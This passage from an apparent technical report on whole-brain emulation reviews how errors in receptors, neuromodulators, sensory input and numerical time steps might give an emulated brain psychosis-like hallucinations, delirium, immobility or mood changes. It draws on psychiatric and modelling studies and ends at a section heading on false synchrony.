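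When the lakes differed only slightly, patients' confidence rose more steeply than the evidence justified. Misjudged precision alone cannot explain this, because even someone who trusts the evidence completely should count it only once. A model with ascending and descending loops fitted the answers better than models without them. Ascending loops were stronger in patients than in healthy people, and among patients they correlated with the severity of delusions (0.61) and hallucinations (0.47). Descending loops were no stronger in patients overall, but they correlated with negative symptoms.

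These correlations come from a small group, and several barely reached statistical significance. The researchers inferred the loops by fitting an equation to people's answers, and did not record signals repeating in the brain. Healthy participants also showed mild circular inference, and *Circular inference in bistable perception* proposes that it helps explain why some ambiguous drawings seem to flip between two views. An emulation that overcounts a little may therefore be copying its original correctly. The effect seems fairly specific, since *No increased circular inference in adults with high levels of autistic traits* found no such increase in autism.

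*Circular inference predicts nonuniform overactivation and dysconnectivity in brain-wide connectomes* found that, in simulated networks modelled on whole-brain wiring, circular inference caused overconfidence and raised activity more in some regions than others. A team that saw a few overactive regions in an emulation might therefore look for a local fault when the actual error was slightly weak inhibition everywhere.

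### Are expectations too strong or too weak?

The best-known evidence for overly strong priors comes from Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*. They recruited 59 people in four groups: those with a psychotic illness who heard voices, those with a similar illness who did not, those who heard voices every day but had no diagnosis, and those with neither voices nor a diagnosis.

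Participants repeatedly saw a checkerboard and reported whether they heard a tone with it. At first, the tone usually played at a volume each person could just detect, so they learned to expect it with the image. Over the 360 trials, the researchers made it fainter or left it out more often. People in all four groups sometimes reported a tone that had not played. Those who heard voices in daily life did so more often and with more confidence, whether or not they had an illness.

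When people reported an absent tone, the parts of their brains that respond to real tones were more active than when they correctly reported silence. This suggests that they heard something rather than guessed. Powers and colleagues fitted a model to the answers and found that voice-hearers gave more weight to their expectations relative to the sound. People with a psychotic illness, including those who didn't hear voices, were slower to register that the link between image and tone had become less reliable. So hallucinations and psychotic illness may depend on partly different errors.

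Other researchers think hallucinations come from expectations that are too weak. When people speak, even silently, the brain predicts the result and damps its response. If the prediction is too weak, people's own inner speech may seem to come from someone else. *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis* describes some evidence that this process is impaired in people with more severe hallucinations, but notes that the findings are inconsistent. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* cites a brain-imaging study that also fits the idea of weak expectations. In that study, the auditory cortex of people who hallucinate responded less than usual to the unexpected presence or absence of speech.

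Later work supports the result of the tone experiment more strongly than any single explanation for it. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* reports a similar effect in people at high risk of psychosis. In May 2026, *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* described the evidence from such experiments as consistent across several samples. It also noted an apparent conflict among studies of speech. In some, people prone to hallucinations expect to hear speech in any noise, while in others, the expectations created by a particular sentence affect them more.

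The December 2025 modelling study *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* is a more direct challenge. It represented a strong prior as slow learning, since someone who learns slowly keeps old expectations when the evidence changes. Models with slow learning failed the study's criteria for explanations worth pursuing. A model that began with a bias towards hearing sounds but learned normally predicted that the bias would fade during the task, but in patients it doesn't. These results show that "strong prior" can refer to several mechanisms that make different predictions. They do not refute Powers and colleagues, whose model weighted priors differently.

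A single scale from weak to strong priors now looks too simple to explain psychosis. *Predictive Inference Alterations in Psychosis Proneness Show Task‐Dependent Signatures*, published in July 2026, found that people prone to psychosis relied more on explicit cues about what they were going to see, while the influence of their own recent perceptions was altered in a different way. The study suggests that weak expectations about basic sensory features can coexist with strong expectations at higher levels. One error might therefore make an emulation hear its own thoughts as voices, and a separate error might make it too sure who is speaking.

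### Dopamine and false importance

In *Psychosis as a State of Aberrant Salience* (2003), Shitij Kapur proposed that dopamine helps to mark events as important, or salient. If the brain releases it at the wrong moments, a passing car or a stranger's cough may seem full of meaning. On this account, a delusion, such as belief in a conspiracy or a divine message, is the person's fairly ordinary attempt to explain these very unusual experiences.

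Substantial evidence from drugs links dopamine to psychosis. Amphetamine makes neurons release more dopamine and can cause psychosis in people with no history of it, while most antipsychotics block the D2 dopamine receptor. Kapur suggested that antipsychotics reduce the false sense that things are important and leave the person to work through the delusion, which would explain why delusions often fade gradually. But antipsychotics do much less for negative symptoms and memory problems, so excess dopamine is unlikely to explain all of schizophrenia.

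Salience and precision may be related. A September 2026 review, *Frontal–striatal–thalamic circuit dysfunction and inferential processing between internal representations and external events*, presents a hypothesis that places both in a circuit linking the frontal cortex, the thalamus and the striatum, a deep structure that receives much of the brain's dopamine. Under this hypothesis, the striatum adjusts how much weight predictions and sensory information receive, and a fault there disturbs how beliefs are updated.

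Timing would be the main difficulty in an emulation. The emulation could have the right average amount of dopamine in the striatum but release it after the wrong events, and measuring the average would not reveal the error. The effects of a wrong dopamine setting also might not be proportional to the size of the error. *Dynamical system modeling in schizophrenia*, another review from September 2026, describes a model in which raising the effectiveness of dopamine at its receptors eventually made regular firing chaotic.

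### Networks that change state by themselves

Attractor theories describe psychosis as a loss of stability, without reference to expectations. An attractor is a pattern of activity that a network tends to settle into and stay in. For instance, remembering a phone number may depend on a group of neurons that keep exciting each other after the person has stopped looking at it. Attractors are often pictured as basins in a landscape. Random spikes can push activity out of a shallow basin and into another pattern, but they disturb it only slightly in a deep one.

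Loh, Rolls and Deco (2007), in *A Dynamical Systems Hypothesis of Schizophrenia*, simulated a network that could either stay quiet or hold one of several memories. They varied the currents through two kinds of receptor. NMDA receptors respond to the excitatory transmitter glutamate and stay active long enough to help sustain firing. GABA receptors respond to GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter.

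Reducing NMDA currents by 4.5% made the network lose memories more often and made it easier to distract. Loh and colleagues compare this to the poor attention and memory of schizophrenia, and they link the lower firing rates to its negative symptoms. When they also reduced GABA currents by 9%, the resting state and the memories both became less stable. In a simulated minute without any input, activity wandered between rest and two different memories. Loh and colleagues suggest that hallucinations and loosely connected thoughts could arise this way.

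The reductions in excitation and inhibition did not cancel out. Dopamine may act on the same currents. According to *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*, one model predicts that D1 dopamine receptors stabilise such networks by increasing NMDA and GABA currents, and that D2 receptors destabilise them by reducing both.

*Linking Microcircuit Dysfunction to Cognitive Impairment* (Murray, Anticevic et al., 2012) studied how a network of 2,560 neurons remembers a location. Neurons that prefer that location or nearby ones keep firing after the stimulus has gone. Reducing NMDA currents in the inhibitory neurons by 3.25% widened this active group. The remembered location then drifted more, and distractions farther from it could interfere. With much weaker inhibition, memories appeared at random locations without any stimulus.

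The team then compared the model with healthy volunteers who had received ketamine, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors. Ketamine made the volunteers more likely to say that a new location matched one they had memorised, but only when the two were close together. Their errors on distant locations did not increase significantly, and they did not forget the original locations more often. The model had predicted this pattern. Murray and colleagues cite a similar finding in people with schizophrenia, and *Schizophrenia is associated with a pattern of spatial working memory deficits* (Starc, Murray and colleagues, 2016) also reports results in patients consistent with weakened inhibition.

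The models show which way behaviour changes as NMDA receptor currents weaken, but not how much weakening a human cortex would tolerate, so an emulation team should not treat 3.25% or 4.5% as a limit on acceptable error. Murray and colleagues sent all the excitation between their neurons through NMDA receptors, and they acknowledge that a model with other excitatory receptors would tolerate more. They also adjusted the original network to withstand reductions of about 1%.

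### Voices from a pruned network

*Drs. Hoffman and McGlashan Reply* answers a critic who thought that their network of 148 artificial neurons was too simple to explain hallucinated voices. Hoffman and McGlashan had trained the network to recognise 30 words and to use its memory of earlier words to fill in unclear ones. They then removed its weakest memory connections and tested it on new sentences with silent pauses between them.

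Removing up to about 65% of the network's connections improved its performance. Removing more than 77% made it produce words during pauses in the input. The words followed from what it had just heard. After certain nouns, for example, it produced "won't". The researchers estimated that the change from best performance to hallucination corresponded to losing only another 20% of synapses, because the weakest connections contain few of them. Removing a few whole neurons could also improve performance, but removing many did not make the network hallucinate.

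The criticism is fair, because the network produced only single words and only after real speech, whereas patients often hear whole sentences in a quiet room. But the damage to the network resembles a likely emulation error. Human tracers in the fly data tended to omit connections, and a procedure that mostly omits weak ones would prune the brain in much the same way. Like an emulation without plasticity, the network also could not adapt to the loss.

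### What a change to one receptor can do

Ketamine shows that psychosis-like symptoms do not require a brain that developed abnormally. Loh and colleagues note that it can produce symptoms like those of schizophrenia in healthy people, including negative symptoms and problems with thinking. The symptoms begin within minutes and fade as the drug wears off. The resemblance is imperfect, because ketamine causes distorted perceptions, detachment and strange ideas more often than clear voices. Ketamine blocks an excitatory receptor but also acts on others, and researchers haven't settled how blocking an excitatory receptor leads to weaker inhibition. One possibility is that low doses mainly affect inhibitory neurons.

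Anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis is a more severe example, in which the immune system makes antibodies that remove NMDA receptors from the surface of neurons. *Anti-NMDA-receptor encephalitis* (Dalmau, Gleichman and colleagues, 2008) described 100 patients, mostly young women. All had psychiatric symptoms or memory problems, and many had first seen a psychiatrist. Later, 88 became less responsive, 86 developed abnormal movements and 76 had seizures. With treatment, 75 recovered or had only mild lasting problems. In cultured neurons, the receptors returned after the researchers removed the antibodies.

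This is the strongest evidence that an error in one type of receptor could make an emulation psychotic. The error would be easy to make, because a scan reveals so little about receptors. In many patients with the illness, agitation and delusions precede unresponsiveness and seizures, so a team that sees psychotic symptoms in an emulation should check for more dangerous activity. The recoveries give some reason to hope that correcting the parameter would help, though patients often need months to recover and have a brain that can repair itself.

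### The missing step from synapse to symptom

If a team discovers that its emulation's NMDA currents are 5% too weak, it cannot calculate how this affects the precision of the emulation's expectations. Precision is a quantity in a theory of perception, and a single change to a receptor could alter it in different directions in different circuits.

Researchers disagree about how serious this gap is. *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry*, a review from January 2026, argues that the parts of the theory correspond to cortical wiring, which makes its parameters biologically meaningful and its claims testable. *Predictive coding in psychopathology*, from the same month, asks whether the theory describes a mechanism or only redescribes symptoms metaphorically, and suggests that its breadth may be a weakness. For emulation, the sceptics have the better case at present, because even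 a good match between a theory and the layers of the cortex would not let anyone convert a conductance into a precision.

Inferring an error from behaviour is no easier, because different errors can have the same effect. In the imaginary tone example, two different errors made the tone equally loud. Jardri and colleagues point out that circular inference can also look like a simple change of weights when people judge a continuous quantity, such as position. In the memory network, Murray and colleagues could reduce NMDA currents in excitatory and inhibitory neurons together without changing how sharp the remembered location was. They could also repair the effects of weak inhibition in two ways, by reducing glutamate release or by strengthening GABA currents. A repair that restores normal answers might therefore leave the original error in place and add a second one.

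Researchers could test for circular inference more directly in an emulation than in a patient. They could send a brief signal into a sensory area, record it in the higher areas, and measure how much of it returns. If they blocked the return path in a small isolated circuit, they could see whether the later activity depended on the returning signal. This would show whether a signal was circulating, but not what the emulation believed as a result.

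### What an emulation might report

The errors would probably produce different symptoms, and many standard cognitive tests would miss them. Powers and colleagues found that their groups differed only when the tone was absent or so faint that people would usually miss it, not when it was at each person's normal threshold. Jardri and colleagues found that overcounting was unrelated to working memory, as measured by digit recall. An emulation could therefore do well on hearing and memory tests and still hear voices or jump to conclusions.

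The following table applies these findings to emulations. The reports are inferences, and several errors could produce any one of them.

| Error | What the emulation might report | A test that could miss it | A better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overly strong expectations | A voice or tone in silence | Recognising clear sounds | Many silent trials after it has learned to expect a sound |
| Evidence counted repeatedly | Certainty after a faint hint | Choosing the likelier answer | Rating its confidence when evidence is weak |
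| Slightly weak inhibition | A memory that is nearly right | Telling distant locations apart | Telling close locations apart after a delay |
| Unstable attractors | Thoughts or images that arrive from nowhere | A short task with constant input | A minute or more without input |
| Badly timed dopamine | Ordinary events that seem meant for it | Reasoning puzzles | Asking which irrelevant details seem important |

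Visual illusions might also help with diagnosis. *What visual illusions teach us about schizophrenia* predicts that ascending loops make people less susceptible to illusions and descending loops make them more so. An emulation that judges the lengths of lines more accurately than its original did could therefore have a fault. The evidence from patients is mixed, so a change in susceptibility to one illusion would not be enough for a diagnosis.

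A team should give the original the same tests before the scan, because healthy people also report hearing some tones that were not played and count some evidence twice. It should also record whether the original heard voices. Hallucinations alone do not establish illness, since some voice-hearers in the tone experiment had no diagnosis, and some people live with voices without seeking treatment. An emulation that hears a voice in silence does not necessarily have a wrong parameter, because people can also hallucinate when they lose sensory input.

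Delusions may take longer to appear than hallucinations. Hearing a false tone takes less than a second, but according to Kapur, people usually need repeated strange experiences before they settle on an explanation. A test run of ten simulated seconds might reveal hallucinations but would be far too short to reveal delusions.

The content of a belief is a poor guide to whether an emulation is deluded. An emulation that says strangers are watching its thoughts, can stop time and have replaced its body may be right, whereas a human patient who says the same is almost certainly deluded. The team would have to ask how the emulation reached the belief, how sure it is, and whether it changes its mind when the evidence changes. Even a healthy emulation might reach very strange conclusions if nobody has told it what it is.

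## Missing brain chemistry and missing sensation

An emulation with correct synapses and ion channels could still start in a state that no healthy brain is ever in, such as having no dopamine or no signals from the eyes. Early emulations are likely to have omissions like these, because current models mostly leave out neuromodulators and few have a realistic body. Patients provide fairly direct evidence of the effects, because a drug or disease can deprive an adult brain of one chemical, and an injury can deprive it of one sense, while most of the wiring stays the same.

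### What the wiring map leaves out

Many neuromodulators act outside synapses. They spread through the fluid between cells and affect any neuron that has the right receptor. According to *Neuroendocrine modulation sustains the C. elegans forward motor state*, some neurons release them without the usual release sites, so a map of synapses would miss their output.

Neuropeptides are small protein fragments that often act as neuromodulators. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the roundworm *C. elegans* has genes encoding at least as many neuropeptides as it has neurons. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals differed from what the anatomy predicted, and the researchers traced part of the difference to signalling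 outside synapses by testing mutant worms. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presents a draft map of this "wireless" network, in which several of the main hubs are little-studied neurons. An emulation team that dropped neurons with no obvious function to save computing power might delete some of these hubs.

Many datasets also lack gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells. The first worm connectome listed about 600 gap junctions and 5,000 chemical synapses, but the images behind many larger maps are too coarse to show gap junctions reliably. In mammals, gap junctions connect many inhibitory neurons and help them fire together. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, remove used transmitter and excess potassium. A model that tracks potassium but has no glia to remove it could drift towards seizures, though a simple model in which potassium never builds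 up doesn't need glia for this purpose. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the importance of both gap junctions and glia unresolved.

The scan also records the brain in an unusual state, because the original is under deep anaesthesia or dying. Without oxygen, the levels of transmitters and ions change within minutes, so even a perfect chemical record would be a poor starting point. The loss of ongoing activity may matter less. In some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient until the brain is electrically silent, and patients usually wake with their memories. But their brains still have the cells that make neuromodulators and return them to normal levels. An emulation without this regulation would keep whatever levels the modellers had set.

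### One circuit, several outputs

The pyloric circuit discussed earlier is part of a cluster of 26 to 30 neurons in crabs and lobsters that also produces a slower chewing rhythm. *Dopamine*, a review of the chemical's effects on movement, describes how neuromodulators recruit individual neurons into one rhythm or the other. Dopamine alone changes the neurons' currents, the strength of their synapses and where spikes begin. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* reports that more than 30 substances act on this cluster. The cluster's wiring diagram therefore doesn't determine what it will do at a given moment.

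In some animals, one substance can set off a whole behaviour. *Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network* gives the examples of moths leaving their cocoons and sea hares laying eggs.

Neuromodulators also affect how much other errors matter. *Neuromodulation and Individuality* explains that a large difference in a parameter may have almost no effect at one level of a neuromodulator, while a small difference changes behaviour at another. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* reports that applying several neuromodulators together at moderate concentrations made the pyloric rhythm more similar across animals. If human circuits behave similarly, leaving neuromodulators out of an emulation could make otherwise harmless synaptic errors matter. An error budget measured without neuromodulators might not hold once they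 are added.

### Awake but not acting

*Unique Presentation of Akinetic Mutism and Coexisting Thyroid Storm Relating to Stroke* (Kurukumbi, Dang and colleagues, 2014) defines akinetic mutism as a state in which a patient appears awake but does not move or speak. The cause is usually damage to circuits linking the frontal lobes with deeper structures. These patients are not paralysed. *Differential Diagnosis and Management of Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome after Traumatic Brain Injury* notes that they may swat a fly or answer a ringing phone.

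Loss of dopamine can contribute to akinetic mutism. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Case report*, describe a 19-year-old who developed akinetic mutism and severe parkinsonism (slowness, stiffness and tremor) after surgeons fitted a tube to drain fluid from his brain. His symptoms improved dramatically with levodopa (L-dopa), which the brain converts into dopamine. Drugs that block dopamine receptors can also cause parkinsonism, so a person can lose movement even when all their dopamine-producing cells are alive.

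*The Human Frontal Lobes and Frontal Network Systems* reports that levodopa seems ineffective in akinetic mutism, while dopamine agonists, which act on the receptors directly, appear to help. It adds that agonists may fail too if the damage has destroyed the receptors. The evidence comes mostly from individual cases, so the 19-year-old's recovery doesn't seriously contradict this. An emulation team could similarly increase the dopamine that each neuron releases, or add a constant signal at every dopamine receptor, but neither would help if the modellers had left the receptors out.

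Oliver Sacks's *Awakenings* (1973) describes the most famous recoveries. His patients were survivors of encephalitis lethargica, an epidemic brain disease of the 1910s and 1920s that damaged dopamine-producing cells in the midbrain. Some had barely moved or spoken for decades. When Sacks gave them L-dopa in 1969, many began to walk and talk, and their memories and personalities were recognisably intact. One woman felt that it was still 1926, although she knew it wasn't. But many later developed tics, mania or hallucinations, or swung abruptly between frenzy and immobility, and small changes of dose could have huge effects. Sacks had no comparison group, and the disease had damaged more than the dopamine system.

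These cases suggest that a motionless emulation might have an intact mind and might recover if the team corrected its dopamine, but that the correction could be hard to maintain. In catatonia, another state of immobility and silence, *Evidence-based consensus guidelines for the management of catatonia* cites a small group of patients who improved on levodopa but became more psychotic. That fits the link between dopamine and false importance, so a team that raised dopamine to get an emulation moving would need to watch for delusions.

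### Delirium

Delirium is a sudden disturbance of attention and awareness that gets better and worse over hours. Patients lose track of where they are, and some see things that aren't there. Some are agitated, but others lie quietly, and staff often miss the quiet form. For *The delirium experience* (2002), Breitbart, Gibson and Tremblay questioned 101 cancer patients who had recovered from delirium. About half remembered it, and those who did rated their distress at an average of 3.2 out of 4.

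A shortage of acetylcholine, a neuromodulator important for attention, is enough to cause delirium. Drugs that block its receptors, such as atropine, can cause delirium in healthy people. *A comparison of physostigmine and benzodiazepines for the treatment of anticholinergic poisoning* (Burns, Linden and colleagues, 2000) reported that physostigmine, which slows the breakdown of acetylcholine, reversed the delirium in 87% of patients. Sedatives calmed some patients but did not clear the delirium.

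Delirium has many other causes, including infection and surgery, and raising acetylcholine doesn't reliably help in those cases. Van Eijk, Roes and colleagues (2010) tested rivastigmine, which also slows the breakdown of acetylcholine, on 104 delirious patients in intensive care (*Effect of rivastigmine as an adjunct to usual care with haloperidol*). The drug did not shorten the delirium, and the researchers stopped the trial early after 12 of the 54 patients on rivastigmine had died, compared with 4 of the 50 on placebo.

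An emulation built without acetylcholine would resemble the poisoned patients more than those in intensive care, so restoring acetylcholine might well relieve its delirium. It probably wouldn't help delirium caused by errors throughout the wiring.

### Mood and anxiety

There is only weak evidence that an emulation with too little serotonin would be depressed. In *The serotonin theory of depression*, Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues (2022) reviewed 17 studies, most of which were themselves reviews, and found no consistent link between depression and low serotonin. Levels of serotonin's main breakdown product were no different in depressed people than in others. A study of up to 115,257 people found no link between depression and a gene that affects how neurons reabsorb serotonin. Lowering tryptophan, which the body needs to make serotonin, had no effect on the mood of most healthy volunteers.

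*A leaky umbrella has little value* (Jauhar, Arnone and colleagues, 2023), a reply by 35 researchers, objected that the review had neglected vulnerable people. Among people who had recovered from depression and were not taking antidepressants, lowering tryptophan reduced mood by 1.9 standard deviations on average, or 1.06 without one outlying study. The reply also cites a brain-imaging study in which 17 depressed people released less serotonin than others after taking amphetamine. *Serotonin's Role in Mental Health Is More Complex than We Thought* (Hlavinka, 2026) notes that many of the 17 also had Parkinson's disease. Philip Cowen, who co-wrote the reply, told Hlavinka that serotonin probably plays a role in depression but is "not the main factor".

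The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Low serotonin doesn't seem to cause depression in most people, but it can lower the mood of some who have been depressed before. The original person's psychiatric history would therefore affect the emulation's risk. Neither side's evidence covers an emulation with no serotonin, because the tryptophan experiments only reduce serotonin production for some hours.

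Other chemicals affect mood too. Alec Coppen, who proposed the serotonin hypothesis in 1967, also considered an excess of the stress hormone cortisol (Jauhar, Cowen and Browning 2023, *Fifty years on*). Around half of people with Cushing's syndrome, in which the body is exposed to too much cortisol, become depressed, and many improve when doctors bring the level down. In a large trial in Parkinson's disease, the dopamine agonist pramipexole relieved depression, and improved movement explained only a minority of the effect, according to *Reduced striatal dopamine transmission as a transdiagnostic substrate of psychomotor retardation*. The causes of anxiety are no clearer. Drugs that increase the release of noradrenaline, a neuromodulator involved in arousal, can provoke panic, but mainly in people who already have panic attacks. If an emulation were miserable or frightened, the team running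 it could not tell from its mood which chemical to adjust.

### Lost control of sleep

Encephalitis lethargica also revealed where the brain controls sleep. The neurologist Constantin von Economo noticed that patients who slept almost constantly had damage towards the back of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, while those who could not sleep had damage towards the front. One of the chemicals involved, orexin (also called hypocretin), keeps people awake. *Reduced number of hypocretin neurons in human narcolepsy* (Thannickal et al., 2000) found that people with narcolepsy had lost 85–95% of the neurons that make it. People with narcolepsy fall asleep during the day, and many suddenly go limp when they laugh. They can also have vivid hallucinations as they fall asleep. An emulation that lacked orexin might switch between waking and sleep in the same way.

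An emulation that could never sleep might deteriorate more slowly. *Severe sleep deprivation causes hallucinations and a gradual progression toward psychosis with increasing time awake* (Waters, Chiu and colleagues, 2018) reviewed studies of people who stayed awake for long periods. Distorted perception and anxiety appeared within 24 to 48 hours, more complex hallucinations and disordered thinking followed, and by the fifth day some people seemed acutely psychotic. An emulation might never become tired if its model left out substances such as adenosine, which accumulate during waking and partly cause the need for sleep. If the model included this accumulation but not the sleep that clears it, the emulation would probably get worse the longer it ran.

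### A network that hallucinated without input

A brain adjusts to the signals it usually receives, so cutting them off can have stranger effects than darkness or silence. *Charles Bonnet Syndrome* (Reichert, Seriès and Storkey, 2013) demonstrated one possible mechanism for the condition of that name, in which people who have lost their sight see detailed images of people, animals or patterns.

They used a network with three layers of artificial neurons above its input. Each neuron switched on at random, with a probability that depended on its input and on its own excitability. They trained one version on simple shapes and another on 60,000 handwritten digits, until each could produce such images itself as well as recognise them. Then they added homeostatic plasticity with this rule:

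change in excitability = rate × (usual activity − current activity)

A neuron that fires less than usual becomes easier to excite. This helped the network at first. When the researchers blacked out 65% of each image, the network recognised the images much less well, but it recovered almost completely as its neurons adjusted.

When they removed the input entirely, activity dropped and the network stayed silent at first, though its neurons were becoming more excitable. Then it suddenly began to represent digits or shapes that weren't there. The neurons had returned to their usual level of activity by recreating the patterns that the input used to produce. Patients who lose their sight abruptly also tend to go hours or days before the images start, about as long as homeostatic plasticity takes.

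Three variations matter for emulations. First, random specks as input caused hallucinations sooner than no input. Second, when the network was shown the same normal image throughout, it eventually began to see others in its place, because neurons that the image didn't activate had become too excitable. An emulation in a bare, unchanging virtual room might therefore hallucinate even if its eyes worked. Third, low acetylcholine, modelled as a weaker influence of input relative to feedback from higher layers, made hallucinations start earlier. Modestly strengthening the input made a hallucinating network see the real image again.

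Homeostatic plasticity could help an emulation tolerate other errors, but in the network it also led to hallucinations. An emulation without it could not hallucinate by this route, and one with it would probably look normal in a short test. When Reichert and colleagues let the network go on learning from blank input, the hallucinations stopped, but only because it learned to represent blankness. An emulation that kept learning while blind might similarly lose its ability to see.

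The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Altieri and Battaglini (2026), in *Beyond Hyperexcitability*, note that most people with poor sight never have such hallucinations. They also cite experiments in which researchers stimulated the visual cortex magnetically to make people see flashes. The strength needed varied more among patients who hallucinated than among others, but was not consistently lower. Altieri and Battaglini conclude that excitability is unstable, not simply raised. However, patients with worse hallucinations did need weaker stimulation, as expected from the network, so these results don't refute the explanation.

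### How often people sense what isn't there

*Epidemiology and phenomenology of the Charles Bonnet syndrome in low-vision patients* (Christoph, Boden and colleagues, 2024) found the syndrome in 13 of 50 patients. Their hallucinations usually lasted seconds and did not frighten most of them, but six of the 13 did not realise at first that the images were unreal.

Missing limbs cause phantom sensations more often, and many of these sensations are painful. Kooijman, Dijkstra and colleagues (2000) surveyed people who had lost an arm or hand (*Phantom pain and phantom sensations in upper limb amputees*). Limakatso, Bedwell and colleagues (2020) pooled 39 studies of amputees (*The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain in people with amputations*).

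Healthy people can also hallucinate within days of losing normal sensory input. Bexton, Heron and Scott paid students to lie in bed wearing frosted goggles and cuffs that limited touch (*Effects of decreased variation in the sensory environment*, 1954). Merabet, Maguire and colleagues blindfolded volunteers for five days (*Visual hallucinations during prolonged blindfolding in sighted subjects*, 2004).

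| What was missing | Source | How many were affected |
|---|---|---|
| Much of their sight | Pooled studies cited by Altieri and Battaglini | 19.7% had Charles Bonnet syndrome |
| Much of their sight | Christoph and colleagues | 26%, including people who saw only patterns |
| An arm or hand | Kooijman and colleagues | 76% had phantom sensations, 51% phantom pain |
| Any limb | Limakatso and colleagues | 64% had phantom pain |
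| All sight, for five days | Merabet and colleagues | 10 of 13 had visual hallucinations |
| Detailed sight and touch, for a few days | Bexton and colleagues | 14 of 14 saw lights or simple patterns, 3 saw whole scenes |

The studies measured different things, so their rates are only roughly comparable. Expectation may also have raised the rates for healthy people. In *The contribution of nondeprivation factors in the production of sensory deprivation effects*, Orne and Scheibe (1964) put volunteers in an ordinary room, told them it was a deprivation experiment, and gave them a panic button. These volunteers reported more of the expected symptoms than people who believed they were in a control group.

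Phantom limbs probably need a different explanation from Charles Bonnet syndrome. Many amputees feel the limb as soon as they wake from surgery, before homeostatic plasticity could have had much effect, which suggests that the brain's map of the body persists without input. The pain may come partly from the damaged nerves. *Peripheral nervous system origin of phantom limb pain* (Vaso, Adahan and colleagues, 2014) reports that numbing the nerves near where they enter the spinal cord temporarily stopped the pain in leg amputees. An emulation of the brain alone would have no damaged nerves, so it might avoid some of this pain. However, it would be missing its whole body, which is not true of any patient.

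### Signals that are wrong instead of missing

Modellers can't leave out the body's signals, because the brain also responds to the absence of a signal. For example, cells in the brainstem adjust breathing according to the carbon dioxide in the blood. An emulation has no blood, so modellers have to choose a carbon dioxide level for these cells, and a level that is too high might feel like suffocation.

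Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues (2013), in *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, asked three people without a working amygdala to take a breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide. All three had a panic attack, although external threats hardly frightened them. Only three of 12 healthy people panicked. An emulation whose amygdala barely worked could therefore still be terrified, without any cause in its virtual surroundings, if its simulated carbon dioxide level were wrong.

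### What a single setting can correct

Setting a single number might be enough to make up for some of these omissions. Dopamine agonists help people with Parkinson's disease move, even though the drugs reach the whole brain and don't imitate the precise timing of natural dopamine release. Physostigmine likewise clears delirium without targeting particular neurons. An emulation team could similarly adjust the average level of dopamine or acetylcholine and compare the emulation's sleep, movement and attention with recordings of the original person's.

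But a setting that suits one circuit can be wrong for another. In *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, Weintraub, Koester and colleagues (2010) studied 3,090 people with the disease. Problems such as compulsive gambling or shopping affected 17% of those taking a dopamine agonist and 7% of the others, probably because a dose high enough for the circuits that control movement overstimulates those that handle reward. *Localization of chemical synapses and modulatory release sites in the cardiac ganglion* cites evidence that the same neuromodulator can have different effects on one circuit depending on where and how it is released, which may matter even in the nine neurons that control a crab's heart.

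To model neuromodulation more accurately, modellers would need to know which receptors each neuron has, and mapping these may have to wait for expansion microscopy. The timing of neuromodulator release is harder to recover because dead tissue holds no record of it. Sensors in living brains can detect only a small fraction of the hundreds of known neuromodulators, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

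Missing sensation is easier to correct in principle, because a team can supply images, sounds and touch without knowing more about the brain. But the input must be varied and realistic, because random noise made Reichert's network hallucinate sooner. The team also needs normal values for signals from inside the body. Hormone tests, sleep records and breathing measurements would provide some of these cheaply, but only while the original person is alive.

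## Time steps, rounding and delays in the simulation

Even a model with the right wiring, parameters and chemistry can behave abnormally if the computer solves its equations badly. In the simplest method, forward Euler, the computer calculates how fast each quantity, such as a neuron's voltage, is changing. It then updates the quantity as if that rate stayed constant for one time step, and repeats the process.

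### When the step is too long

Suppose a voltage v decays towards zero with a time constant T, which is the time it takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. Its rate of change is −v/T, so after a step of length h:

new v = v − h × v/T = (1 − h/T) × v

If T is 10 milliseconds and the voltage starts at 100, the length of the step decides what happens:

| Step | Multiplier | First three values | Result |
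|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.9 | 90, 81, 73 | Close to the true decay (90, 82, 74) |
| 5 ms | 0.5 | 50, 25, 12.5 | Decays too fast (true values 61, 37, 22) |
| 15 ms | −0.5 | −50, 25, −12.5 | Alternates in sign while shrinking |
| 25 ms | −1.5 | −150, 225, −338 | Alternates in sign and grows without limit |

The multiplier becomes negative when the step exceeds T, and falls below −1 when the step exceeds 2T. The fastest process in the model therefore limits the step size, as *Numerical Integration*, a guide to the simulation program SNNAP, points out. With a 1-millisecond step, the calculation would become unstable for any process with a time constant below 0.5 milliseconds, and some gates in sodium channels respond that quickly.

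Such a failure can go unnoticed in spiking models because the program resets a neuron's voltage after every spike. Pauli, Weidel and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducing Polychronization*, examined a well-known network that used 1-millisecond steps and found voltages that often reached about 1,000 millivolts, whereas real spikes peak at around 40. The simulation kept running, and a single neuron with constant input fired at nearly the right rate. But the intervals between its spikes varied by about 12%, compared with 0.3% with 0.1-millisecond steps, and an observer could have mistaken this irregularity for ordinary biological noise.

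A step that is short enough to be stable can still distort timing. With 1-millisecond Euler steps, an excitatory synapse with a time constant of 2 milliseconds decays as if its time constant were about 1.4, and an inhibitory synapse with a time constant of 10 milliseconds decays as if it were about 9.5. Inhibition then lasts 6.6 times as long as excitation instead of 5 times, an increase of about a third. In the model of mouse cortex by Sanzeni and colleagues, slowing inhibition by about a fifth was enough to make activity oscillate. The comparison is rough, since the response times in that model depend on more than synaptic decay. For simple decay, programmers can avoid the problem by multiplying the decaying value by e^(−h/T) at each step, where h is the step length and T is the time constant. This is exact for any step length, but the equations that produce spikes have no such exact formula.

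### False synchrony

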